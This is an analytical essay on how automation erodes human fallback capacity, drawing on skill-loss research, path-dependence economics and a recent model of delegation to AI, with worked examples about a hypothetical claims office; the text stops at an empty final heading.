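# How reliance on automated systems removes practical alternatives

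## What it means to lose a practical alternative

Automation moves a task from people to a machine or a program. Software now sorts claims that clerks once read, and computers hold hospital records that nurses once kept on paper. After such a change, an organisation's rules usually still allow staff to do the work themselves, and a manual explains how. But staff may no longer be able to do it, or may manage only a limited number of cases or a limited time. Their ability can decline for years without anyone deciding that it should.

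A *practical alternative* is a way people could do a task without the automated system, at a stated volume and quality and with a stated amount of notice. A *formal alternative* is a way of doing the task that the rules still permit or a manual still describes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. The *fallback* is the practical alternative that an organisation uses when the system is unavailable or someone has stopped it.

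Planners saw early that an organization could be permitted to work without its computers yet be unable to. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for ADP Contingency Planning* (1981) advised US federal agencies on "automatic data processing", as computing was then called. A few years earlier, according to the guidelines, an agency could reasonably plan to work manually if its computers failed; by 1981 there were "but few situations in which it is even possible". The guidelines also warned planners not to assume that staff would learn what to do by reading the plan after a disaster, because the people with a role in it must already know how to carry it out.

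### What the fallback has to do, and for how long

To usefully answer "Could we go back to doing this by hand?", someone must specify how much work has to be done, how well, how soon and for how long. Business continuity, the branch of management that plans for disruptions, has standard terms for some of these conditions. The international standard ISO 22301, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Business continuity*, defines business continuity as the capability to go on delivering "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity". The glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* pages lists two related quantities. The maximum tolerable period of disruption is the time until the harm from not doing the task becomes unacceptable. The minimum business continuity objective is the lowest level of service the organisation will accept in the meantime.

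The length of an outage can by itself determine whether a fallback is practical. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a safety guide from the US federal office for health information technology, recommends that each patient care area in a hospital hold enough paper forms for at least 8 hours without the electronic record. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued an alert about caring for patients after a cyberattack. It advised hospitals to prepare for life- and safety-critical technology to be offline "for four weeks or longer", as quoted in HealthITSecurity's *Joint Commission Releases Guidance on Preserving Patient Safety After Cyberattack*. Eight hours is about 1% of that time. A hospital can print more forms, but working at paper speed is harder for staff to sustain for a month than for a single shift.

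Quality matters because people can produce more by accepting lower quality. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In one numerical illustration, the checker fails and the staff catch 21.5% of errors if they are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound work. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 20%, they catch 50.6% of errors with no more skill. Any figure for what a fallback can do is therefore imprecise without a stated standard of work.

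Advance notice matters because training takes time. In another calculation, Gan and Gan assume that new training takes four periods to have any effect and that staff lose 10% of their capability in each period. An organisation that needs 1 unit of capability throughout must then start with 1.372 units, because three rounds of loss reduce that to 1 just before the new training takes effect. The rates are invented, but whatever the rates, a promise to retrain people after a failure does not protect work that falls due before the training takes effect.

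A second automated supplier offers a different kind of protection from a manual fallback. Irene Isaac's 1985 *Guide on Selecting ADP Backup Processing Alternatives*, written for the National Bureau of Standards, describes twelve options for an agency that loses its computers, most of which use other computers elsewhere. It lists "reversion to manual processing" separately. According to the guide, this may work if documented manual procedures duplicate the automated ones, but may be impractical if those procedures are out of date, and planners seldom expect it to meet critical needs in full. ONC also treats paper forms and training in their use separately from the remote backup site and the read-only copy of the records.

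A second computer is often the better protection when the volume of work is large, but it gives nobody practice at the task. It may also be no help when the organisation wants to stop using the automated method because that method is making bad decisions, since another supplier's product may make the same ones.

### A claims office

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 claims a day, which 50 clerks process by hand at 20 each. Some years after the office automates the work, it still has the manual, but only 10 staff remain, and four of them can still process claims by hand, at 15 a day each. *Fallback capacity* is the share of normal volume that the fallback could handle at acceptable quality, which here is 60 claims a day, or 6%. During a five-day outage, 5,000 claims arrive and the four clerks process 300, leaving 4,700 unprocessed.

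| Stage | Staff able to do the work | Claims each per day | Fallback capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 50 | 20 | 1,000 (100%) |
| After staff cuts, if all who stay keep the skill | 10 | 20 | 200 (20%) |
| Six of the ten cannot process a claim | 4 | 20 | 80 (8%) |
| The other four have slowed down | 4 | 15 | 60 (6%) |

Most of the fall comes from the staff cuts, which show on the payroll. The changes in skill then remove 70% of what the cuts left. The skill changes are much harder to see, because all ten people are still on the staff list and nothing happens on an ordinary day that would prompt an *incident report*, a record of an event that caused harm or nearly did. Hiring back to the old headcount would not be enough, because at 15 claims each, the office would need 67 clerks to do what 50 used to do.

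The same four clerks might be a good fallback for a smaller job. If only 50 of each day's claims are urgent, and the clerks can pick those out without the software, they can finish those 50 with some time to spare. But if claims now arrive only through the software's own web page, fallback capacity is zero, however skilled the clerks are.

The office can thus lose its alternative in three ways: its people lose the skills to work without the system, the equipment and outside services they would need become unavailable, or institutional habit sets in, meaning that budgets, staffing levels, procedures and rules come to be based on using the system.

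### Skills, and Bainbridge's argument

Skills disappear in two ways. *Skill erosion* happens when a person or organisation loses an ability through lack of practice. *Never-learning* happens when newcomers don't acquire an ability because the system does the work through which they would have learned it. The four slow clerks have eroded skills, while the other six may never have processed a claim by hand.

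*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects operators, mainly in the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include the rare and difficult tasks, but operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

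Bainbridge describes how operators lose both physical skill and knowledge of a process when they stop controlling it themselves. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for some years may be a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or a misjudged action. Their knowledge of the process fades because people recall well what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that practice. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

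People who start work after a plant is automated may never learn to run it by hand. The first people to supervise it had done so, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems of the day were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An early record of successful takeovers may therefore be a poor guide to how the plant will fare once those first supervisors retire. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

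This five-page argument draws on studies of process operators, memory and attention, but it contains no measurements of the same people before and after automation. Its remark about later generations is a worry rather than a finding. People also sometimes resist losing a skill. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. They warn that users may never develop the basic skills that expertise in those tasks requires. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) uses the phrase "shadow learning" for finishing a task with AI while missing the practice that builds the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) distinguishes having access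 to AI from staying actively involved in the work when the AI is already more capable. Skills can also go unlearned without AI. ONC considers it likely that many health organisations have employees who do not know how to work in a paper-based setting.

Lost skill is different from *automation complacency*, which is reduced checking of a system's work because it has been reliable. A complacent expert may still have excellent *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does the task with the automated help switched off. "Deskilling" has several meanings. Bainbridge uses it for a job reduced to monitoring, and Mitchell and colleagues use it for skills that decline. It can also mean a management strategy of simplifying jobs so that an employer can hire less skilled labour, which is a separate subject about pay and control of the work.

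### Equipment, services and institutional habit

People who remember how to do the work still need the means to do it. Isaac's guide for the National Bureau of Standards explains that an agency might be unable to replace its hardware because the model is obsolete, the maker produced only a few or has gone out of business, or the agency had customised it. A paper form, a telephone line or a staffed counter can also become impossible to replace, and often somebody else decides whether it stays available. Under the bureau's 1981 guidelines, planners should frequently review commitments made by outside organisations, in case those organisations have forgotten or neglected them.

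Institutional habit can result from sensible accounting. In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee that unpractised staff will lose skill, and they weigh the cost of practice against the errors it prevents. While it works, a better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch, so managers provide less practice. In the illustration, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal running and 75.0% when the checker first fails. The organisation with the best checker has no routine practice, and its detection rate falls from 99.3% to 21.5%. The result depends on people and the checker doing overlapping work. Where a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, managers could have reason to provide more practice.

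Loss through one channel can lead to loss through the others. When few people can do the work by hand, paying to maintain the old equipment looks like waste, and managers stop writing manual work into procedures. Once the equipment has gone, nobody has anywhere to practise, and the rules soon describe only the automated method. Budgets that assume the system will be used leave out the posts in which people used to learn, and deadlines that suit a machine leave no time to do a case slowly. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes "vicious cycles" even within the skills channel, as people gradually lose the ability to take over. These effects are a form of *path dependence*, in which earlier choices change which later ones are available and how much money or effort they take. Path dependence can end in *lock-in*, where leaving the current method takes more money or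 effort than those who could leave are able or willing to spend.

Switching off an automated system does not restore the old way of working. *AI Debris* (2026) observes that organisations removing an AI system often expect their old capabilities to return by themselves, even though the skilled staff, their unwritten knowledge and people's confidence in human judgement may all be gone. It cites a 2018 case study of an accounting firm in support.

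### When the loss is harmless and when it matters

Much of this loss is harmless. Some skills, such as typewriter repair, are obsolete, and other abilities are easy to get back. *Restoration time* is how long it takes to bring a lost alternative back to a stated capacity. If it is comfortably shorter than the disruption the organisation can tolerate, and the cost is small, there is little reason to keep the alternative ready. The National Bureau of Standards thought that most of a typical computer centre's workload could wait for long periods, and that a few organisations could manage without the centre for as long as two weeks. Bainbridge similarly says that a plant should just shut down if doing so is simple and inexpensive, an option that an aircraft in flight does not have.

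Sometimes a human fallback would be useless even if everyone had kept up their skills. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and argues that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Keeping an alternative also costs money, and the 1981 guidelines say that no safeguard should cost more than putting up with the problem. In an illustrative calculation by Gan and Gan, guaranteeing that staff catch at least half of all errors during any interruption adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. It adds nothing for organisations with weaker checkers, because their staff keep enough skill anyway.

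Losing a practical alternative matters most where people remain accountable for the task. Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work. A reviewer who can no longer do the task may be approving work every day without being able to judge it, so the loss can cause harm even when the system is working.

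In other cases, the questions are how much harm a failure would do and how long recovery would take. If a late claim costs the hypothetical office a few days' interest, and an agency can send trained clerks within the week, a fallback capacity of 6% is probably a reasonable saving. If the claims pay for people's medicines and a new clerk needs six months' training, the office has had a serious problem since well before the outage.

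## Path dependence: why early choices can become hard to reverse

Organisations usually give up working by hand step by step, without deciding outright to do so. They might buy a system, leave a vacancy unfilled, then cancel a contract for printed forms, and each step makes the next one look more sensible. Economists have studied sequences like this since the 1980s, mostly by asking how one technology beats another in a market. Their theories explain fairly well why people keep using a method they might not choose if they were starting again. Whether an organisation still has a fallback depends on what happens to the unused method in the meantime, which these theories explain much less well.

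### The typewriter keyboard

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses its history to show how a small early lead can last. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters, jammed when struck in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. The arms maker Remington took on manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival machines without typebars did not have the jamming problem. Some of these rivals used a layout whose middle row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

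In David's explanation, the turning point was touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then preserved that keyboard's lead. One of them, *technical interrelatedness*, means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. An employer's typewriter and a typist's training were of little use unless they matched. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the similar example of railways, where new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another.

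*Economies of scale* arose because each QWERTY machine gave students more reason to learn QWERTY, and each QWERTY typist gave employers more reason to buy a QWERTY machine. David compares this to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. If the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough, its share eventually approaches 100%, and which colour that is depends a lot on luck in the early draws.

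*Quasi-irreversible investment* is time or money that people cannot easily recover or put to another use, here the hours typists had spent memorising the keys. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while converting machines was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers changed the machines to suit the typists.

All three conditions for path dependence are easy to find in an automated claims office. The software has to fit the web page, the payment system and the habits of the staff. Its supplier improves it as more offices buy it, and the office can't get back the money it spent on installation.

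Skill plays a different role in automation than it did with QWERTY. Typists' skills held QWERTY in place, and experienced clerks give manual work some protection for the same reason, since somebody has already paid for their training, but that protection lasts only as long as their careers. David notes that firms had little reason to train typists who could take the skill to another employer, and that the US Navy, which was not a typical employer, experimented with retraining. Once most offices have automated, workers also have little reason to learn manual claims work, because few other employers would pay for the skill.

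The Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to the layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. David doubted that people would use the switch much. Every owner could select Dvorak's layout, but it was a practical alternative only for those who could type on it.

### Arthur's model, with numbers

Arthur (1983) modeled this kind of competition mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a later version of which appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. In the model, people who need to replace worn-out equipment arrive one at a time, in random order. Each person chooses whichever of two methods, A or B, has the higher payoff at that moment, and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The payoff from each method rises with the number of people who have already chosen it, for example because experience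 with the method leads to better versions of it.

Take someone who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be what the two methods would be worth to this person if nobody else used them, and let *s* be the benefit from each additional user. If the methods already have *n*A and *n*B users, the person chooses A when

*a* + *s* × *n*A > *b* + *s* × *n*B, or equivalently *n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

People give up the method they prefer once the other method's lead in users exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the benefit each user adds. From then on, both types of people choose A, the leading method, so its lead can only grow.

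Suppose claims offices are choosing between automated and manual processing, with invented payoffs measured in thousands of pounds a year.

| Type of office | Automated processing | Manual processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handles large volumes | 60, plus 2 per existing user | 25, plus 2 per existing user |
| Handles unusual claims | 25, plus 2 per existing user | 50, plus 2 per existing user |

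For an office with unusual claims, the threshold is (50 − 25)/2 = 12.5, so it automates once automation has at least 13 more users than manual work. If 40 offices are automated and 28 are manual, automation would be worth 105 to it and manual work 106, so it chooses manual work. If only 27 are manual, manual work would be worth 104, so it automates. By the same arithmetic, high-volume offices would switch to manual work if it ever had at least 18 more users than automation.

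Until one method reaches its threshold, each new office is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If the two methods start level, automation has an 18/(13 + 18), or 58%, chance of getting 13 ahead before manual work gets 18 ahead. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix on the 1989 version, reverses this formula, giving the method with the nearer threshold the smaller chance.) One method will almost certainly take all the new users, and which one depends on accidents of timing. Arthur stresses that it need not be the one that would have been better in the long run.

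Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. When automation is 13 offices ahead, a subsidy of just over £1,000 a year would persuade the next office with unusual claims to work by hand. With 200 automated offices and still 27 manual ones, automation is worth £425,000 to that office and manual work £104,000, so the subsidy would have to exceed £321,000. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to bring back the excluded method could drive out the dominant one instead, so a government would find it difficult to keep both in use this way.

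Two competing methods can both survive if extra users eventually stop adding benefits, or if one method does something the other cannot. Arthur reports that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton. Manual claims work might survive in the same way if enough claims were too unusual for the software to handle.

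Arthur also thinks the most common real case doesn't quite fit any of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. This seems to describe automation better than a race decided by luck does, since an office may have had excellent reasons to automate.

### What happens to the method nobody chooses

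Arthur deliberately left time out of the model. Payoffs depend only on how many people have chosen each method, so in the example manual processing is worth 104 to a newcomer on the day the market tips and still 104 twenty years later. No new office uses it after the market tips, but if the automated system vanished, the next office could work by hand as well as ever.

In practice, methods need upkeep. Suppose that after the market tips, three of the 27 manual offices close or convert each year, and only offices still working by hand count as users. The basic value of manual work also falls by 5 a year in this example, as trainers retire and printers stop making the forms.

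| Years after tipping | Manual offices left | Basic value of manual work | Worth to a newcomer, with decay | Worth to a newcomer in Arthur's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 | 50 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 18 | 35 | 71 | 104 |
| 6 | 9 | 20 | 38 | 104 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 104 |

An office that needs at least 50 to stay open could return to manual work after four years, when manual work is worth 60, but not after five, when it is worth 49. Nothing else distinguishes the fifth year, so an office using the software would have no reason to notice that it could no longer go back.

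Decay also makes it harder to return to manual work. In the original version of the model, taking away the automated method would send everyone back to it, and manual work would then improve as users returned. After nine years of decay, no single office could make that move. Manual work would be worth 5 plus 2 per user, so 23 offices would have to be working by hand before it was worth 50, and somebody would have to organise them or cover their early losses.

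Decay also reduces the lead needed to tip the market. If printers and trainers close for unrelated reasons while both methods are still in use, and the basic value of manual work drops from 50 to 35, a lead of 6 is enough to tip the market instead of 13. A manual method can therefore lose its remaining support even if its rival gains no users and doesn't improve.

These rates are made up, and real ones must vary widely. Paper forms keep for years, but Bainbridge's process operators could lose their fine timing through lack of practice. Gan and Gan's model of staff who check for errors includes this kind of skill loss, and in other models people lose skill as they delegate more. Fixed costs can speed the process up, because fewer and fewer users share the cost of keeping a service open.

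### Is lock-in a mistake?

Other economists have challenged both the keyboard history and the conclusions people draw from it. David accepted Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. If they are right, QWERTY is locked in but adequate, even though it is the best-known example of lock-in to an inferior technology.

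Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, that the term "path dependence" covers three different situations. Path dependence is first-degree when an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a company that has paid for a machine may sensibly keep using it after a better one comes out, as long as running the old one costs less than buying and running the new one. Path dependence is second-degree when people regret the choice later but could not have known better at the time. It is third-degree when a better option was feasible and people knew enough to choose it but did not. (The paper's abstract calls such errors "irremediable", but the definition in the text requires that a remedy exist.) Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a failure, and that it should be rare because anyone who can see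 a better option has a chance to profit from it.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply this to a payoff table from Arthur's 1989 article, in which technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B would be better if enough people used it. People who knew the table could see that B would win and choose it from the start. Even if they could not, an owner of B could pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected users, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450. They also point out that early leads do not always last. Sony had been selling its Betamax video recorder for two years when RCA brought VHS machines to the American market in 1977. VHS recorded for longer and was outselling Betamax within months.

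David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that this definition makes examples scarce by construction, because if everyone would gain by leaving even after paying all the costs of leaving, sensible people would already have left. In David's and Arthur's usage, lock-in means only that a system has settled into a state, good or bad, that it will not leave without some outside push. David also argued that the cost of escape is itself a loss if a different early choice would have avoided it. The early choice may therefore have been a mistake even if leaving is now too expensive.

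David seems to be right about the definition, and Liebowitz and Margolis are right that lock-in alone isn't evidence of a mistake. But neither side asks whether the alternative still exists. The hypothetical claims office could lose all its manual capacity through either first-degree or third-degree path dependence. It would be a first-degree case if the managers foresaw every consequence and the savings were worth it. It would be a third-degree case if they knew that a few hours of practice a month would keep the clerks capable, and that this was worth the money, but skipped it because the claimants would be the ones harmed by an outage.

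Ownership also looks like a weak remedy for the loss of manual skills. Sony could promote Betamax because it stood to profit from it. Nobody owns the ability to process claims by hand, so nobody has a comparable reason to subsidise it through years of disuse. The most likely exception is a large employer that expects to need the skill itself, and whether keeping it is worth the expense depends on how likely an outage is and how much it would cost.

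### How choices narrow inside an organisation

Arthur's users are separate buyers who each choose once, whereas an organisation makes many connected choices, and its departments can make it harder for one another to change. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) presents a three-stage theory of this process. The organisation begins with a fairly wide range of choices, although its history already favours some of them. An event or decision then sets off self-reinforcing processes that narrow the range. The last stage is lock-in, in which, according to the summary in *Knowledge and Networks*, no realistic alternative remains.

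In the claims office, coordination would narrow the range of options if the payments department timed its work to the software's nightly output. Routines and equipment also come to complement one another, as when the office buys scanners and managers set targets that only someone using the software can meet. Staff get faster with the software every month, so the manual method looks worse by comparison even if nobody has become slower at it. Expectations also narrow the options, because if each department assumes the others will never go back to paper, none has a reason to keep its own part of the paper process.

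A manager who wanted one team to work by hand again would have to change the payment schedule, the targets and the other departments' plans at about the same time. An organisation can therefore be locked into automation while its clerks are still fully skilled, although they will probably lose some of that skill once they stop practising.

Sydow and colleagues built their framework from studies of technologies and did not specify how fast choices narrow. People inside organisations also keep some freedom to act. For example, the night-shift operators Bainbridge described kept up a practice that the official routine had dropped.

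### Acting before the effects are known

Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, describes a dilemma about when to intervene. Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, they have adapted other equipment, jobs and rules to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

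Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. They should choose options whose mistakes will show up soon and do limited damage, keep watching for those mistakes, and keep other options open so that a correction is quick and affordable. The claims office could follow this advice by automating one team at a time, signing a short contract, and having another team keep working by hand until the software had been through a difficult year.

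David similarly suggests that governments try to delay a market's commitment until people know more about its consequences, though he accepts that people go without the benefits in the meantime. Collingridge's approach is more useful to an organisation that has already automated, because a decision can stay correctable after it is made, as long as people can still carry out the correction. A contract clause may give the office the legal right to cancel the software, but in the example with decay, that right would have stopped being useful in the fifth year.

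The ignorance described in Collingridge's dilemma applies only partly here. Managers have been able to foresee the general problem since the National Bureau of Standards and Bainbridge wrote about it in the early 1980s. They usually do not know how far it has progressed among their own staff, but they could find out fairly cheaply.

### Telling disuse from loss

People may leave a method unused because another suits them better, or because they can no longer use it. Most of these theories were developed to explain the first reason.

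| Theory | Why people do not go back | What happens to the unused method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David on keyboards | Typists and machines fit each other | It stays available to anyone who learns it |
| Arthur | The other method has too many users | Nothing |
| Arthur's model with decay added | The same, and the old method is worth less each year | In time, nobody can use it on their own |
| Liebowitz and Margolis | Switching is not worth the cost, or nobody organises it | Left open |
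| Sydow and colleagues | Routines, coordination and expectations all assume the current method | It stops being realistic, whether or not the ability survives |
| Collingridge | Other equipment, jobs and rules have adapted | Correction gets slower and dearer, for whatever reason |

Usage figures cannot distinguish a manual method that is merely unused from one that has been lost, because neither has any users. The rules and the staff list cannot distinguish them either. To tell them apart, someone would have to remove the reasons for avoiding the manual method, by switching the system off, covering the extra cost and adjusting the deadlines, and then see what the staff produce when asked to do the work by hand.

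If the claims office had merely stopped using its manual method, its ten remaining staff would process about 200 claims a day, rather than 60, as soon as they had the forms. The office has lost the capacity to process the other 140, and money and goodwill will not restore it immediately.

The following days are also informative, because clerks who are only out of practice should speed up quickly, while those who never learned the method will improve only as fast as someone can train them. A missing form or a closed telephone line will hold everyone back until somebody replaces it. Repeating the exercise every year or two would test the decay assumption directly, because results should get worse each time if the method decays, but under Arthur's original model they should stay the same however long the method has been out of use.

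Such a test has its own problems. Staff who know the software will be back on Monday may not try very hard, which would make unused capacity look like lost capacity. Managers may pick their most experienced clerks, which would do the opposite. Each test also gives staff some practice, so an office that tests often will have more fallback capacity than a similar office that never does.

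## Models and arguments about dependence across a whole society

An office that can no longer process all its claims by hand may be able to borrow clerks from other offices. Suppose there are 20 offices like the hypothetical one, each with four clerks who can each process 15 claims a day without the software. If the software fails at one office, the other 19 could lend it their 76 clerks, who would process 1,140 claims a day, more than the 1,000 that arrive. But if all 20 offices use the same software and it fails everywhere, no office has clerks to lend, and each can process only 60 claims a day.

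Each office can therefore have a reasonable plan that works only if the others don't need help at the same time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies this idea to humanity as a whole, whose resilience has historically depended on its parts failing in unrelated ways. Other recent work argues that a society could lose abilities more or less permanently, or that people could become unable to stop using AI even if they wanted to.

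### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population with two numbers. *H* is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first term is learning, and *α* sets its speed. People learn only from work they still do themselves (1 − *D*), and they improve more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The factor (*H* + *ε*) reflects the assumption that people need some skill to gain more, with *ε*, usually 0.01, representing what training can achieve when nobody has any skill left. The second term is forgetting. At a given rate *β*, people forget faster the more skill they have and the more of the work they delegate.

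Delegation changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

Here *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* is how strongly they respond to the difference. The last term is social pressure, which grows with the population's average delegation, *D̄*, and *δ* is its strength. If everyone is alike, *D̄* equals *D*.

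The population can settle in either of two stable states, depending on where it starts. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as *K* is below 1. In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability, which is always stable. With the baseline values *γ* = *δ* = 0.5, delegation grows whenever *K* − *H* + *D* is above zero. Suppose *K* is 0.9. If people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their work, the sum is −0.03, so they delegate less and less and their skills improve. If they start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate 10%, the sum is 0.2, so they delegate more and more until they have lost nearly all their skill.

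Park and colleagues report that capability collapses when *K* rises above about 0.85. This threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation added. It does not appear in the equations, where the skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. In the simulations, average capability at the end is above 0.80 when *K* is below 0.80, but only 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse to random fluctuations that push people over the boundary between the two states. The starting point must matter too, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work, like the less fortunate group above. A more skilled population would probably have a higher threshold.

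In the same simulations, people keep some skill if they regularly practice without AI or if the AI sometimes breaks down. At *K* = 0.9, their capability is 0.13 with an AI that never fails and 0.35 with one that is unavailable a quarter of the time.

### How long relearning would take

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This can be checked with their equation, in which capability, *H*, grows at a rate of *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*) if people stop delegating altogether (*D* = 0). With *ε* = 0.01, people who have half their capability relearn at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 × *α*, or 0.255*α*. People who have none relearn at 0.01*α*, about 25 times more slowly.

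Learning starts slowly but speeds up as soon as people know a little. The supplement to *The enrichment paradox* says a population takes about 2,000 time units to get from no capability to half, while the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same *ε*. Solving the equation with the baseline *α* of 0.05 gives about 92 units. The 2,000 figure equals 1 divided by the starting rate of 0.0005, which suggests it was calculated as if learning never sped up.

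With the baseline *β* of 0.03, recovery is not much slower than loss. People who delegate everything fall from 95% capability to 5% in about 98 time units, and people who delegate nothing recover from 5% to 95% in about 113. If the fall took a decade, the recovery would take under twelve years.

The speed of recovery from nothing depends heavily on *ε*, which nobody has measured.

| Value of *ε* | Relearning rate at no capability | Time from no capability to half, with *α* = 0.05 |
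| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01*α* | 92 units |
| 0.10 | 0.10*α* | 45 units |
| 0.25 | 0.25*α* | 29 units |

In effect, *ε* stands for everything outside the population's own current skill, such as retired experts, books, foreign colleges and firms that never automated. Setting it near zero assumes that almost none of this exists or is useful. Park and colleagues took the idea partly from *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes because its host does the work for it. But a country that has forgotten how to process claims by hand can ask another country, while *Buchnera* has no way to get its lost genes back from a relative.

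The second equation contains a more believable trap, because people who have relearned half of a skill are still worse at it than an AI with a *K* of 0.9 and will start delegating again unless something stops them. They could recover the skill but have no reason to, which is close to what economists call lock-in. The model also leaves out equipment and services, and if those have gone, restoration could take longer than any of these figures.

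### What the data can support

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from one result in each of several fields, using *β* = −ln(1 − loss)/time. In one study, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies fell by 21% after 12 weeks with AI, which gives a *β* of 0.02 per week. Each estimate fits one unknown to one observation, so the fit is always exact, and a straight line, or a single drop in the first week followed by no change, would fit the end-point equally well. The formula also leaves out *α* and *ε*, so these studies provide no evidence about recovery.

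Some of the losses in the model are guesses. In one simulator study, 38% of airline pilots failed certain tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of capability over 20 years. But a failure rate depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70, every pilot would fail after slipping from 72 to 69, a loss of about 4% of their skill, while none would fail after slipping from 95 to 75. For navigation, the model uses a 30% decline that Park and colleagues inferred from a correlation between satellite navigation use and worsening spatial memory, but the strength of a correlation doesn't by itself show how much memory anyone lost.

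The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as its *D*. Their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters. That count leaves out the starting level that the equation also needs for each country, so much of the fit may just reflect that countries with high scores in 2003 mostly still had high scores later. Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate. The average score in rich countries fell by 28 points, but 17 of those were lost after 2018, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that these data cannot establish a cause and call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

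One of the model's predictions should already have come true. To measure *K*, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, but its successors would still be well above the threshold.

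People who rely heavily on AI should therefore already be losing skill, although the model gives only a vague idea of how quickly. If the colonoscopy rate continued, a doctor who had used AI constantly since March 2023 would have about 2% of the original skill left by the end of 2026. At the pilots' rate, about 91% would remain. Studies that follow the same professionals for several years should easily distinguish between these outcomes. If they find no collapse in skill, either people keep more skill than the first equation implies or they delegate less than the second one predicts.

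### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

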